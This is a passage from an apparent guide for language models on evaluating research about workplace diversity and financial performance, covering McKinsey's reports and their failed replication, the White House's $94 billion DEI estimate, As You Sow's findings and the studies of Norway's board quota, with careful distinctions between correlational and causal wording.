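It is therefore accurate to write that Green and Hand did not reproduce McKinsey's US result, but too strong to write that they refuted it. The 2015 figure was itself imprecise, with an interval from about 0 to 40 points, so it would also be wrong to present it as firm evidence of a gap that the repeat missed. McKinsey's worldwide results are more precise. The 15-point gap from 2018, with about 147 companies in each quartile, has an interval from roughly 4 to 26 points, and a study of only US companies can't settle whether that gap is real.

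Green and Hand conclude that nobody should rely on the McKinsey studies to argue that US companies can expect better profits from more diverse executives. The wide intervals and the order of the data support this conclusion, which is more limited than saying the studies were refuted.

### Profits in the following year

Green and Hand also worked with Sekou Bermiss, who studies organisations at the University of North Carolina, on *Does Greater Diversity in Executive Race/Ethnicity Reliably Predict Better Future Firm Financial Performance?* (Bermiss, Green and Hand, 2023), which measured diversity before financial results. They recorded the executives of S&P 500 companies in 2011, 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2021, then looked at each company's results in the following financial year. They used nine measures of ethnic diversity, including McKinsey's index with both eight and five groups, and the same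 six kinds of financial result as before.

Summaries of this study differ on what it found. Chicago Booth Review's *Do Diverse Leadership Teams Produce Better Performance* reports that the researchers ran 270 regressions (statistical estimates of the relationship between two things, holding others constant) and that diversity predicted performance in nine of them. It also gives the share as "just under 5 percent", but nine out of 270 is 3.3%.

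The magazine's figure probably comes from the paper's introduction, which gives "just under 5%". The results section reports nine significant results out of 270, or 3.3%, and refers to a table that counts them. Green and Hand's 2024 paper describes the same study but gives the figure as just under 4%. The 3.3% figure is the one to use because it comes with the numbers it was calculated from.

The 270 estimates come from 180 regressions. In 150 of these, the researchers tested one diversity measure at a time. In the other 30, they entered the shares of Black, East Asian, Latino and South Asian executives together, which gives four estimates per regression. If diversity had no relationship with later performance, about 13 or 14 of the 270 estimates would be significant by chance, although the real number could differ because the regressions overlap. Chicago Booth Review reports similar results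 for the share of women.

This is better evidence about future profits than McKinsey's main comparison, and it adjusts for industry, company value, the number of executives, the share of women among them and the company's current performance. But one year may be too short for a new team to change a large company's results. Adjusting for current performance could also hide part of any benefit that a diverse team had already produced. The researchers relied on archived websites for the earlier years and found only 303 companies for 2011.

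Bermiss told Collins, who was writing for the Academy of Management, that diversity at the top of these companies neither predicts financial performance nor hinders it. Caution applies to both claims, because a lack of significant results doesn't rule out either a benefit or a harm.

### McKinsey's reply and its other statements

When Chicago Booth Review asked for comment, a McKinsey spokesperson said the firm had reviewed its research and stood by the findings. The spokesperson described diversity as "associated with a higher likelihood of financial outperformance" and added that McKinsey had been "clear and consistent" in claiming correlation, not causation.

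Green and Hand quote versions of the disclaimer from the 2015 and 2018 editions and report very similar wording in the 2020 edition. McKinsey writes on page 49 of the 2023 edition that "we are not asserting causal links".

Elsewhere the wording suggests that diversity causes better results. Vivian Hunt, a co-author of all four editions and then a senior partner at McKinsey, told Bloomberg Television in 2018 that leading companies pursue diversity because it is "a business imperative and driving real business results". Titles such as *Delivering Through Diversity* and *Diversity Wins* also suggest this. In the 2023 edition, McKinsey refers to "penalties" for low diversity and to the increasing "impact" of diverse boards. A few lines after the disclaimer, it recommends that companies treat diversity policy as "a lever to pull".

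In the same passage, McKinsey accepts that causation could be reversed, with profitable companies spending more on recruitment and so attracting more diverse staff. It considers this unlikely in practice because, it says, most companies it has observed begin a major transformation only when they urgently need one. It gives no figures to support this, and a company can recruit more widely without a major transformation.

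McKinsey's reply is therefore accurate about the disclaimers, but it is hard to accept that everything the firm has published and said has been "clear and consistent". The reply also doesn't explain Green and Hand's result. It stands by the original finding without showing that the finding holds for companies outside the original sample, so a model should report the reply but not treat it as new evidence.

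### Edmans's criticism of the 2023 edition

McKinsey could have responded to the failed replication in its 2023 edition. Green and Hand had already reported the same 54.0% and 51.2% in a working paper in May 2021, more than two years earlier. The 2023 edition's account of its limitations doesn't mention their work.

Alex Edmans, a finance professor at London Business School, considers this the most worrying part of the affair. In a detailed critique, Edmans (2024), in *Discernment matters even more*, argues that McKinsey repeated mistakes that other people had already pointed out. He has four main objections:

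- McKinsey measured diversity after profits.
- It relied on one kind of profit measure, when shareholder returns would capture more, including expectations about the future.
- It recorded only whether a company was above or below the median, which throws away most of the information about its performance.
- It adjusted only for industry and region, although a company's size, age or quality of management could affect both diversity and profits.

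These objections are sound, and anyone can check them against the method section. Edmans also points out that McKinsey estimates how much environmental and social scores rise with diversity but doesn't do the same for profits, though it could have.

Edmans is also right that McKinsey gives no results for the four extra analyses. For ethnicity, McKinsey limited them to years that had been significant in the main analysis, which Edmans calls cherry-picking. According to a footnote, the excluded data were the ethnicity data for boards from before 2023. Choosing analyses by whether earlier results were significant is bad practice, but the footnote suggests that it affected boards and not executive teams.

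Parts of Edmans's critique are inaccurate or overstated. He writes that McKinsey measured profitability by EBIT alone, but the method section gives return on equity for financial companies. He also writes that readers learn about the EBIT measure only on page 47, but a chart note on page 12 mentions it. Finally, he says McKinsey's earlier results were shown to be untrue for other profit measures. Green and Hand tested those measures on different companies and found nothing significant, which is weaker than showing that McKinsey's results were untrue.

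Edmans also notes that the report's six authors are all women, most of them from ethnic minorities, and suggests that they may have wanted to find that diversity matters. This speculation about motive has no bearing on which companies McKinsey studied or when it measured their profits.

Edmans reminds readers that a lack of evidence for a financial benefit from diversity doesn't show that there is none, and that a more careful study might find one.

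### The letter from Congress

On 17 August 2026, a task force of the US House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to McKinsey's global managing partner about the four reports. Its chairman, the Republican Brandon Gill, is investigating what he regards as illegal discrimination in hiring, and the letter also cites a White House estimate of what such policies cost the economy. Gill asked for a reply by 31 August. Some of the material he requested would answer questions that researchers have been asking for years:

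- the datasets behind all four reports, including raw data, sources and any exclusions
- messages about editing, peer review and quality checks
- messages to clients, universities or governments that presented the findings as causal or nearly so
- fee arrangements with any organisation that funded or supported the research

A model should check the letter's claims as it would McKinsey's. Gill writes that researchers have found "zero statistical correlation" between diversity and financial performance, and cites the Chicago Booth Review article, which reports no evidence of a relationship. In the underlying paper, the correlations between the five overall measures of ethnic diversity and later performance were small and positive, not zero, before any adjustments, and hardly any of the adjusted estimates were significant.

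Gill also writes that researchers "cannot recreate the results". This is true, but nobody outside McKinsey has been able to try with the same companies. He adds that McKinsey probably swapped cause and effect. Green and Hand showed that McKinsey measured profits before diversity, which leaves the direction of causation uncertain but does not show that the profits caused the diversity.

The letter does usefully describe how other organisations used the reports. Gill writes that the Nasdaq stock exchange cited McKinsey in 2021 when it sought approval for its diversity rules, and that the investment firm BlackRock cited McKinsey to support a target of 30% board diversity. Both uses concern boards, whereas McKinsey's main results are about executive teams. McKinsey's latest edition when Nasdaq applied, from 2020, had found no significant association between profits and the ethnic diversity of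 boards.

McKinsey responded through the press the next day. According to Fox News' *Corporation targeted by Brandon Gill digs in on ‘diverse workforce’* (2026), a spokesperson agreed with Gill that "race and gender should not guarantee outcomes", but said the firm stood by its research on the "business and economic impact of a diverse workforce". "Impact" implies causation, but McKinsey had told Chicago Booth Review that its research identified only correlation.

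## Deciding whether a report supports a claim about causes

Whether a causal word like "impact" is justified depends on how the researchers made their comparison. A model should check this whatever a report concludes. Two reports from 2026 with opposing conclusions make a good test. The White House's economists estimate that diversity programmes cost the US economy $94 billion in 2023, while the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow links diverse management to better financial results.

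### Four levels of claim strength

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, sort sentences into four levels according to the words they contain. The examples here are invented:

| Level | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | increases, leads to, contributes to | Diverse management increases profits. |
| Conditional causal | a causal verb with may, might, probably or appears to | Diverse management may increase profits. |
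| Correlational | associated with, linked with, predictor of | Diverse management is linked with higher profits. |
| None | no relationship claimed | The report covers 1,482 companies. |

A causal verb still counts as fully causal when it follows "can". "Diverse management can increase profits" is therefore at the top of the scale, although many writers use "can" as if it were a hedge.

Wang and Yu trained a language model to apply the scale and ran it on the conclusions of 81,132 abstracts from observational health studies, in which researchers don't decide who gets which treatment. For this analysis they merged the two middle levels, because earlier research suggested that general readers often can't tell them apart. A language model assessing a source should still keep them separate, because "may increase profits" proposes a cause, while "is linked with higher profits" describes only an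 association.

Cross-sectional studies, a weaker design that measures everything at one time, had about 28% lower odds of a causal conclusion than otherwise similar papers without that label. Follow-up studies had about 11% higher odds. But authors' country and experience also predicted the wording, so a causal verb is a poor guide to the evidence behind it.

### What each study design allows

Wang and Yu explain that some medical journals want to reserve causal words for randomised trials, while other researchers argue that rigorous observational methods can justify them too. The table below is based on the second view and gives the strongest wording that a well-run study of each kind can support. A badly run study supports only weaker wording.

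| Design | Rival explanations it removes | Rival explanations it leaves | Strongest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time comparison | Chance, if the sample is large enough | Confounders, reverse causation, selection | Correlational: "is linked with" |
| Comparison with controls | Also the confounders that researchers measured well | Unmeasured confounders, reverse causation, selection | Correlational: "is linked with, after adjusting for" |
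| Panel with fixed effects | Also lasting differences between companies, and changes that affect them all alike | Other changes at the same companies at the same time, reverse causation | Usually correlational. Conditional causal ("may raise") if the supposed cause came first and other checks hold up |
| Natural experiment | Most confounders and reverse causation, if the outside event had nothing to do with the companies' prospects | Other effects of the same event, doubts about whether the result applies elsewhere | Causal for the companies affected: "raised profits at these companies" |
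| Randomised trial | Confounders and reverse causation | Chance, people dropping out, doubts about whether the result applies elsewhere | Causal: "raised", "caused" |

McKinsey's main results come from one-time comparisons, with the added problem that it measured profits first.

Times Higher Education's *Racial diversity ‘boosts graduate salaries’, finds major study* reports that graduating cohorts with more racial diversity had higher median starting salaries, even after adjustment for student quality and the university's reputation. These adjustments address two obvious confounders but can't rule out unmeasured ones. The study describes diversity as "positively associated" with salaries, but its author told the magazine that the higher salaries reflect clear educational benefits, which is a causal claim.

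A panel follows the same companies over several years. Fixed effects for each company let researchers compare it with its own average, so a lasting advantage such as a famous brand can't explain the result. Fixed effects for each year remove changes that affect every company alike, such as a recession. Neither kind can remove the influence of a new chief executive who recruits more widely and cuts costs in the same year.

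In a natural experiment, an outside event changes diversity at some companies but not others. Researchers have studied legal quotas for women on boards this way. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment. A company might let researchers randomly assign a recruitment method or training course, but no company is likely to choose its executives at random, so trials probably won't settle the argument about executive teams.

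### The $94 billion estimate

The figure comes from *The Economic Consequences of DEI* (2026), Chapter 10 of the White House's annual Economic Report of the President. In it, the Council of Economic Advisers examines diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. The Council could not directly observe which employers favoured minority candidates, so it used a proxy, a measurable stand-in.

The proxy starts with the share of all employees in an industry, state and year who are minority managers (Black, Hispanic or Native American). The council used fixed effects to predict what this share would normally be, and it treats any difference from the prediction as a sign of DEI. Suppose the share rises by 1 percentage point in retail nationwide and doesn't change in Ohio's other industries. If it rises by 3 points in Ohio retail, roughly 2 of those points are unexplained.

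The regression, with shortened names for the variables, is:

Y = α + βₜM + γₜN + ρₜA + W + η + σ + κ + ε

- Y is the logarithm of output per hour in one industry, state and year.
- M is the unexplained share of employees who are minority managers.
- N is the unexplained share who are minority employees but not managers.
- A is the unexplained share who are managers of any background.
- W is a control for pay, the logarithm of the wage.
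- η, σ and κ are fixed effects for each industry in each state, each industry in each year, and each state in each year.
- α is a constant, and ε is the error left over.

The council tests whether an industry with more minority managers than expected produces more or less per hour than expected, given its pay and total share of managers. It estimates a separate β for every year.

For 2023, β is −0.527. Because Y is a logarithm, one extra percentage point in the unexplained share of minority managers goes with about 0.53% less output per hour. The council calculates that industries one standard deviation above the average on the proxy were about 2.7% less productive than those one standard deviation below it.

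The national estimate takes three more steps:

1. The council puts the rise in the proxy by 2023 at 0.90 percentage points, compared with 0.25 if the trend from before 2017 had continued. The difference is 0.65 points.
2. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.527 gives a loss of 0.34% of GDP.
3. US GDP was about $27.7 trillion in 2023, and 0.34% of that is $94 billion.

The council's best argument is about timing. From the 2000s to the mid-2010s, β was close to zero. It became negative in the middle to late 2010s, as employers were expanding DEI, and was statistically significant in most years after that. If industries with more minority managers had always been less productive for an unrelated reason, the link should have appeared earlier.

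The second argument relies on the coefficient for employees who aren't managers, γ, which is not significantly different from zero over the whole period. This counts against the idea that general changes in an industry's workforce explain the result, and the council also takes it as evidence that minority workers are no less productive than others. Both checks are useful, and McKinsey's reports have nothing comparable.

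### What the estimate leaves open

The proxy may not measure DEI at all. The council assumes that without DEI, the share of minority managers would hardly vary after controlling for the fixed effects. But a hotel chain might open in a city with many Hispanic managers, or a state's factories might lose older white managers to retirement. Either would raise the unexplained share without any diversity programme. The data also contain no measure of qualifications, so the council's statement that companies promoted unqualified people is an interpretation of the productivity figures.

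Other studies examine DEI more directly. *The Political Economy of Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion* (McCarty and Steel, 2026) found that the political ideology of corporate leaders strongly and persistently predicted their companies' DEI commitments. Leaders' politics may therefore be a confounder, since they could influence other business decisions too. *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies* (Larcker, McClure and colleagues, 2025) found that diverse hiring rose only slightly after such controversies, and mainly in junior jobs. Public pressure on a company is therefore a poor guide to who its managers are.

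The timing argument doesn't rule out other changes in the same years. For example, the pandemic affected tourism in Nevada very differently from tourism in Nebraska, and fixed effects for industries and states can't fully absorb a shock to one industry in one state. Such a shock wouldn't explain a negative link that existed before 2020, but it could affect the 2023 estimate, on which the $94 billion depends.

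Reverse causation is also possible, because struggling employers may be more willing to appoint minority managers. HCAMag's *Women, racialized CEOs outperform white men* describes a study in which companies disproportionately appointed minority chief executives during downturns. The timing argument partly answers this, because the study covers 1998 to 2013, when the council found no link with productivity. The council cites Green and Hand's *McKinsey’s Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited* to criticise McKinsey for not ruling out reverse causation, but its own regression does not rule it out either, because it compares managers and productivity in the same year.

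The control for pay is harder to defend. The council argues that DEI leads companies to pay their workers less, yet its regression holds pay constant. If DEI lowers pay by lowering productivity, the control hides part of the effect on productivity. Many other things influence both pay and productivity, so the control could also make the estimate too large. Results without the control would help, but the chapter doesn't include them.

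The figures on managers may also be noisy, because they come from the American Community Survey, which covers only a sample of households. In a small state, the survey might include 50 employees from an industry. If 2% of that industry's employees are minority managers, the sample should contain one of them, but it could easily contain none or two, which would put the share at 0% or 4%. The spread in the proxy does look very wide. If the council used the 2023 coefficient for its 2.7% figure, the industries it compares are about 5 percentage points apart (2.7 ÷ 0.527), nearly eight times the national rise of 0.65 points.

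Random error of this kind usually pulls a coefficient towards zero, so noise alone isn't evidence that the council overestimated the effect. The risk of an overestimate is greater if the hours in "output per hour" come from the same survey, because one unusual sample could then distort both sides of the regression. Some industries that the council says "pursued DEI heavily" may just have had an unusual sample that year.

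The step from industries to the whole economy is the weakest. Fixed effects remove changes that the whole country shares, so the unexplained share should average about zero nationwide every year and can't have risen by 0.65 points. The council must have used a different national figure, perhaps the ordinary share of employees who are minority managers, but it doesn't define one. The council then assumes that DEI caused the entire rise above the earlier trend. If DEI caused half of that rise, the same arithmetic would give $47 billion.

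A difference between industries also may not mean a loss for the country as a whole. If good managers moved from one industry to another, the first would become less productive and the second more so. The chapter gives no margin of error for the $94 billion figure.

The council also cites a 2026 paper by Johnston and Wheaton, which it says found that DEI hiring reduced productivity across the economy. The paper does not seem to be publicly available. The council writes that its chapter "explores these findings", so a model should not count the paper and the chapter as separate pieces of evidence.

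Several early responses came from advocates, and some claimed more than the council did. The American Spectator's *The DEI Dividend — In Reverse* reports that DEI "led to lower productivity". The Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *DEI Programs Cost the U.S. Economy $94 Billion a Year* says the chapter confirms that such programmes reduce shareholder returns, which the regression doesn't measure. *The President's Economic Report Claims That DEI Cost the Economy $1.9 Trillion*, from Fair360, which publishes research on workplace inclusion, argues that the chapter's own evidence contradicts its conclusion. The $1.9 trillion in the headline does not appear in the chapter.

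Fox Business' *White House study says DEI policies cost US economy* tells readers that the analysis leaves out gender, sexual orientation and Asian representation. A model that repeats the study's $94 billion estimate as the cost of "DEI" without mentioning these omissions makes the estimate sound much broader than it is.

### As You Sow's report on diverse management

As You Sow released the third edition of its diversity report in July 2026. The analysis covers 1,482 listed US companies from 2016 to 2024, according to its press release, *Greater Diversity in Management Linked to Stronger Financial Performance* (2026). A higher share of Black, Indigenous and other people of colour in management was associated with higher income after tax, return on equity, return on invested capital and free cash flow per share, and with faster growth in revenue and share prices over five and ten years.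 The pattern for women in management was weaker and varied by industry.

The data come from EEO-1 forms, on which larger US employers and many federal contractors report their staff by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. At the EEOC's *Meeting of August 11, 2026* (2026), a lawyer for the agency, which collects the forms, explained that employers count the staff from a single pay period late in the year. The forms don't cover pay, hiring or promotion. Their advantage is that every company uses the same categories.

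Companies must file the forms, but they don't have to publish them, and the agency may not release a company's form. As You Sow therefore depends on forms that companies chose to publish and forms that became public through a records request. Companies that never published voluntarily averaged 19.3% people of colour in management, compared with 23.8% for those that did. If the mix of these two groups changes from year to year, the results could change too.

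Readers must fill in a form on As You Sow's download page, *2026 Capturing The Diversity Benefit* (2026), before they can read the full report. The previous edition, Benton and Ng's *Capturing the Diversity Benefit* (2023), is freely available and describes its method. Benton and Ng matched companies' diversity data with financial data for the same year, then ran simple regressions with one measure of diversity and one measure of performance. Of the 15 financial measures they tested, eight had a significant positive link with the representation of people of colour in management, and none had a significant negative link. We would expect chance alone to produce about one significant result in 15, so the correlation deserves to be taken seriously.

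"Management" in these regressions is much broader than the executive teams in McKinsey's reports. Benton and Ng reproduce Procter & Gamble's form for 2021, which lists 129 executives and senior managers and 7,533 first-level and mid-level managers. They combine the two categories, so executives make up less than 2% of "management" at this company. But As You Sow's 2026 summary, *Workplace Diversity and Financial Performance*, describes the finding as one about "diverse leadership teams".

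If the new edition uses the same method, several rival explanations remain. Company size is an obvious one. Income after tax is an amount in dollars, so large companies will usually have more of it whoever manages them, and they may also have more diverse managers. Benton and Ng ran useful checks with separate regressions by size, industry and year, and the link remained positive in several industries. But each breakdown accounts for only one factor at a time, and the main results adjust for none of them.

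Timing is also a problem, because Benton and Ng matched a 2019 form with growth over the previous five years, so part of the performance came before the diversity. As You Sow's chief executive, Andrew Behar, says in the 2026 release that investors seeking to outperform between 2016 and 2024 "could have bet on diverse management teams". To test that, researchers would have to sort companies by the diversity of their managers in 2016 and measure the returns that followed.

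Selection could also produce the link. The study of chief executives in HCAMag found that women and people of colour performed better than white men, but it notes that discrimination may have stopped all but the most exceptional minority candidates from reaching the top. If the same is true of other managers, companies with more women and people of colour in management might do better because of this selection rather than diversity itself.

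As You Sow's best argument against some of these doubts is that the link with income and return on capital already existed from 2016 to 2019, before many companies made new diversity commitments in 2020, so those commitments did not create it. But a lasting confounder such as company size would also produce an early link.

A model should treat the large numbers in the publicity with some care. An EEO-1 form has 140 boxes for ten job categories, seven racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, so a million data points would fit on about 7,000 forms, many from the same companies in different years. In June, As You Sow's *Shareholders Reject Anti-DEI Resolutions by 99%, Again* (2026) announced that the new edition would cover 1,676 companies and over two million data points. The July release gives 1,482 companies and over one million data points, and doesn't explain the change.

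### From the findings to the recommendations

Both publishers describe their findings at more than one level of the scale:

| Publisher | Wording | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | DEI practices "are associated with significantly lower productivity" | Correlational |
| Council of Economic Advisers | DEI promotion "has led to inefficient management" | Causal |
| As You Sow, July summary | Diverse leadership teams "are linked to better financial performance" | Correlational |
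| As You Sow, June press release | A diverse workforce "drives financial outperformance" | Causal |

As You Sow's causal wording isn't new. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Behar said that Ford wanted a diverse workforce because the company knows "it leads to financial outperformance". Benton and Ng were more careful in the 2023 edition, writing that the available data could not establish causality. Allwork.Space's *As Companies Scale Back DEI, New Study Links Diverse Leadership* (2026) likewise says that the new findings show an association but do not prove a cause.

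Some of As You Sow's recommendations don't depend on whether diversity affects profits. For example, it asks shareholders to support continued collection of EEO-1 data, which would be worth having either way. It also warns boards that they may breach their legal duty to shareholders if they cut diversity programmes for political reasons. As a financial argument, that warning needs evidence that the programmes improve results, but the report measures who the managers are, not what any programme did. The council also lacks evidence about the programmes' effects when it praises the government's orders against DEI for curtailing economic losses.

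A company's demographic diversity can be a poor guide to how it treats its employees. Edmans, Flammer and Glossner (2026), in *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion*, found only a low correlation between demographic diversity and how employees rate their company on inclusion. A study reported in CBS News' *DEI policies brought no financial penalty for companies that kept them* found no detectable reaction from investors or shoppers when companies kept their DEI policies. This study is more relevant to a board deciding whether to keep a programme because it examined the policies themselves, although it doesn't measure productivity.

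The two reports conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they measure different things. As You Sow counts Asian managers, who were the largest minority group in management in its 2023 sample, and the council leaves them out. The council studies output per hour across whole industries, while As You Sow studies profits and share prices at listed companies. Both correlations could be real, but each report's design supports only a claim of correlation.

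For the council's chapter, a model could write:

In a 2026 White House analysis, US industries with more Black, Hispanic and Native American managers than expected for their state and year had lower output per hour in most years since the late 2010s. But the analysis did not measure diversity programmes directly.

For As You Sow's report, it could write:

In a 2026 analysis by the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow, listed US companies with a higher share of people of colour in management tended to have higher profits and faster growth, but the analysis does not show that diversity was the reason.

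## Setting one report against the rest of the research

Once a model has worked out what a report supports, it can compare that with other research. Much of the research on diversity in business addresses a different question from the one the user asked, so it can make a report look confirmed or refuted when it is neither.

### Questions that often get merged

Behind a phrase like "diversity and performance" are several separate choices:

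| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Whose diversity | Directors, executives, managers, all employees |
| Kind of diversity | Sex, ethnicity, nationality |
| Outcome | Profit, market value, share price, risk, social and environmental record |
| What differs between companies | The people they chose, the people a law made them appoint, or their policies |

Most of the academic research is about women on boards, so it is a poor check on McKinsey's results for ethnic diversity in executive teams. Green and Hand's work on S&P 500 companies is much closer to that question.

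Studies of ethnicity below the top level are also a separate matter. *Diversity at the Top* (2026) covers the employees and managers of 391 US companies from 2020 to 2024, and reports both positive and negative links between ethnic diversity and profit. It describes its sample as random but includes only companies that published enough data on ethnicity. As with As You Sow's report, these companies may differ from those that don't disclose such data.

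The outcome a study measures matters just as much. Return on assets is a year's profit divided by the value of what the company owns, so it describes the recent past. Tobin's Q compares the company's market value with the accounting value of its assets, so it also reflects what investors expect. *Board gender diversity, firm risk, and the intermediate mechanisms*, which combines 193 studies, finds that companies with more women on their boards tend to be less risky, but a less risky company isn't necessarily more profitable. *Board Gender Diversity Is Linked to Beneficial Outcomes for Firms*, Konrad's review of a field with over 500 studies, finds clearer benefits for outcomes such as customer safety and social responsibility than for financial performance. A model shouldn't use results about risk, customer safety or social responsibility to support a claim about profit.

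### Women on boards and profits

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. *Women on Boards and Firm Financial Performance* (Post and Byron, 2015), the best-known meta-analysis on boards, combined 140 studies. The average correlation between women on boards and accounting returns was positive but tiny (r = 0.047), and the correlation with market performance was even smaller (r = 0.014). The link with accounting returns was stronger in countries that protect shareholders well. The link with market performance was positive in countries with more gender equality and negative in countries with less.

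Post's university, Lehigh, announced the results in *Gender diversity a plus for corporate boards*. The announcement gives no figure for the strength of either link, although it describes the link with market performance as near zero. It also claims that the study shows how companies can "leverage the presence of women on boards for increased firm performance", which is a causal claim that an average of correlations can't support.

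*Does Gender Matter?* (Pletzer, Nikolova and colleagues, 2015) used stricter criteria, including only peer-reviewed articles that reported the percentage of women on the board and one of three common performance measures. This left 20 studies covering 3,097 companies. The average correlation between the percentage of women and performance was 0.01 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.07), which was not significant.

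These two papers' results are compatible, although a model might call them contradictory because only one found a significant link with accounting returns. Post and Byron's estimate of 0.047 is well inside Pletzer and colleagues' interval. Pletzer and colleagues suggest that Post and Byron's result was significant because of the much larger sample. The papers also aren't independent, since 13 of Pletzer and colleagues' 20 studies are among Post and Byron's 140.

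Later meta-analyses give similar averages. *Women at Multiple Levels of Strategic Leadership* (Edacherian, Karna and colleagues, 2024) drew on 270 studies and found statistically significant correlations with accounting performance of 0.035 for women on boards and 0.029 for women executives. *The Business Case for Women Leaders*, an older meta-analysis covering 117,639 organisations, calls its findings "equivocal". These papers reuse many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

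Edacherian and colleagues go further and argue that women directors improve performance partly by appointing women executives. The evidence for this is thin. When they add women executives to their statistical model, the direct link between women directors and performance falls only from 0.035 to 0.031. They also measure whether a company has women executives, not whether the board appointed them after women joined it. Their conclusion that having women at several levels "can lead to improved firm performance" is fully causal on Wang and Yu's scale, but their data are correlational.

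All these averages could be too high if researchers and journals prefer to publish positive results. Gomoryova (2024), in *Female Leadership and Financial Performance*, tested for this with 1,131 estimates from 96 studies. The average was 0.034 when each study counted equally. Published studies averaged 0.036, while unpublished ones averaged −0.019. Gomoryova found a mild bias towards positive results. After correction for this bias, the average was between 0.009 and 0.023, depending on the method. Although this working paper is itself grey literature, it deals with publication bias more thoroughly than the earlier journal articles.

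Gomoryova also gives separate averages for chief executives (0.041), top management teams (0.021) and boards (0.035), before any correction. These need caution because at least some of the numbers must be wrong. The confidence intervals printed for chief executives and top management teams don't contain the corresponding averages.

### Putting McKinsey's figures on the same scale

Correlations are hard to compare with a claim that diverse companies are "27% more likely to outperform". But there is a rough way to convert them. If both measures follow a bell curve and r is small, then:

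gap between top and bottom quartiles ≈ 100 × r percentage points

The gap here is the difference between the top and bottom quartiles in the share of companies with above-median performance. A correlation of 0.047 would mean that about 52.4% of companies in the top quartile for women on boards beat the median, compared with 47.6% in the bottom quartile. This conversion from correlation to gap assumes a bell curve, which real data on boards don't follow closely, but it works tolerably well for Green and Hand's study of ethnicity, where r was 0.02 and the gap was 2.8 points.

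McKinsey's relative figures can be converted too, if the shares in the top and bottom quartiles average about 50%:

| Research | Women as | Reported result | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post and Byron, accounting returns | Directors | r = 0.047 | 5 points |
| Post and Byron, market performance | Directors | r = 0.014 | 1 point |
| Pletzer and colleagues | Directors | r = 0.01 | 1 point |
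| Edacherian and colleagues | Directors | r = 0.035 | 4 points |
| Edacherian and colleagues | Executives | r = 0.029 | 3 points |
| Gomoryova, after correction | Directors, executives and chief executives | r = 0.009 to 0.023 | 1 to 2 points |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Directors | 27% more likely | 12 points |
| McKinsey, 2023 | Executives | 39% more likely | 16 points |

McKinsey's gaps are several times larger than the academic averages. They may still be right, because McKinsey studied large listed companies and used a different measure of profit. But a model that cites only McKinsey will lead users to overestimate the link that researchers usually find.

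### Norway's board quota

None of these averages can show whether appointing women changes a company's results. Norway's quota comes closer to testing this because the government introduced it for reasons of gender politics, not performance, and applied it to all public limited companies. Women's share of the seats on these boards rose from about 5% in 2001 to roughly 40% by early 2008.

Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar (2012) concluded that Norway's board gender quota reduced the value of the companies it covered. Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022) re-examined the evidence in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited* and concluded that the quota had no significant effect on value.

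Ahern and Dittmar's short-term evidence came from an event study, which measures how share prices react to news. On Friday 22 February 2002, Norway's trade minister, Ansgar Gabrielsen, surprised the market by telling a newspaper that he supported a quota. Ahern and Dittmar took the return of each of 94 companies on the Oslo stock exchange and subtracted the average return of US companies in the same industry. Over the five trading days centred on that Friday, the Norwegian companies did 2.57% worse. Those with no women on the board did 3.52 percentage points worse than those with at least one.

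They also looked at Tobin's Q up to 2009 and estimated that companies with all-male boards had lost about 20% of their value. Newspapers and magazines reported the findings widely. According to Eckbo and colleagues, The Economist wrote in 2011 that the quota had "seriously damaged" the companies' performance.

### Why the two studies disagree

Eckbo and colleagues reanalysed the same event, using the same companies where they could. A model should therefore look at whether the objections are sound, rather than treat the two papers as independent results that cancel out.

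One objection is that Ahern and Dittmar's five-day window includes the market's reaction to news they don't mention. On the Saturday, a leading business newspaper reported that Gabrielsen no longer supported a quota, and the market could first react on Monday. When Eckbo and colleagues separated the days, they found no significant change on the Friday and a significant drop of 1.99% on the Monday, after the news that a quota had become less likely.

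Another objection is about statistical significance. Share prices tend to move together, so 94 companies on one exchange in one week don't provide 94 independent measurements. If N is the number of companies and ρ is the average correlation between the daily returns of any two of them, then treating them as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of:

√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 94 companies and a typical correlation of 0.1, the true standard error would be √(1 + 93 × 0.1), or about 3.2, times as large as the one Ahern and Dittmar's method gives. After allowing for the correlation, Eckbo and colleagues found no significant fall over the five days or on any single day.

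That correction also weakens Eckbo and colleagues' own point about Monday. If Monday's drop could easily be chance, it isn't evidence that investors wanted a quota. They accept this and conclude that the evidence fits a neutral effect.

Company size may also explain part of the original result. Companies with all-male boards tended to be smaller, and shares in small companies may have fallen that week for reasons unrelated to their boards. When Eckbo and colleagues split the same 94 companies by revenue instead of by whether they had women on the board, shares in the 69 smallest fell by 3.66% and shares in the 25 largest by 0.53%.

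The dispute about Tobin's Q turns on an instrumental variable. This is something that predicts the supposed cause but has no other route to the outcome, so researchers can use it to isolate the effect of the cause. Ahern and Dittmar used the share of women on each board in 2002, since companies with fewer women had to change more. Eckbo and colleagues object that this share is closely related to company size, which affects Tobin's Q directly. Their tests support the objection:

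- When they used companies' sales in 2002 in place of the share of women, they got similar results.
- The apparent effect of the quota showed up only in 2008, during the financial crisis.
- It was no longer significant when they left out five state-controlled companies, which already had more women on their boards and could raise money more easily in the crisis.
- It was also not significant when they measured boards in 2001, before 29% of listed companies had begun to adjust.

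The objections about dates and standard errors are strong, and either alone would cast doubt on the short-term result. The argument about size is less conclusive, because size and board composition are hard to separate in so few companies.

Eckbo and colleagues also examined five rounds of news about the quota between 2002 and 2005. Share prices moved significantly in only one, rising in March 2002 when the government proposed the law. But Norway's parliament approved a large gas field the same day, and foreign oil companies listed in Oslo rose as well, even though the quota didn't apply to them.

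Profits are a separate question from share prices. Matsa and Miller (2013) found that return on assets at listed Norwegian companies fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to similar private companies, which the quota did not cover. Eckbo and colleagues found a similar fall in data up to 2009, but no significant difference when they extended the data to 2013.

### Quotas and boards in other countries

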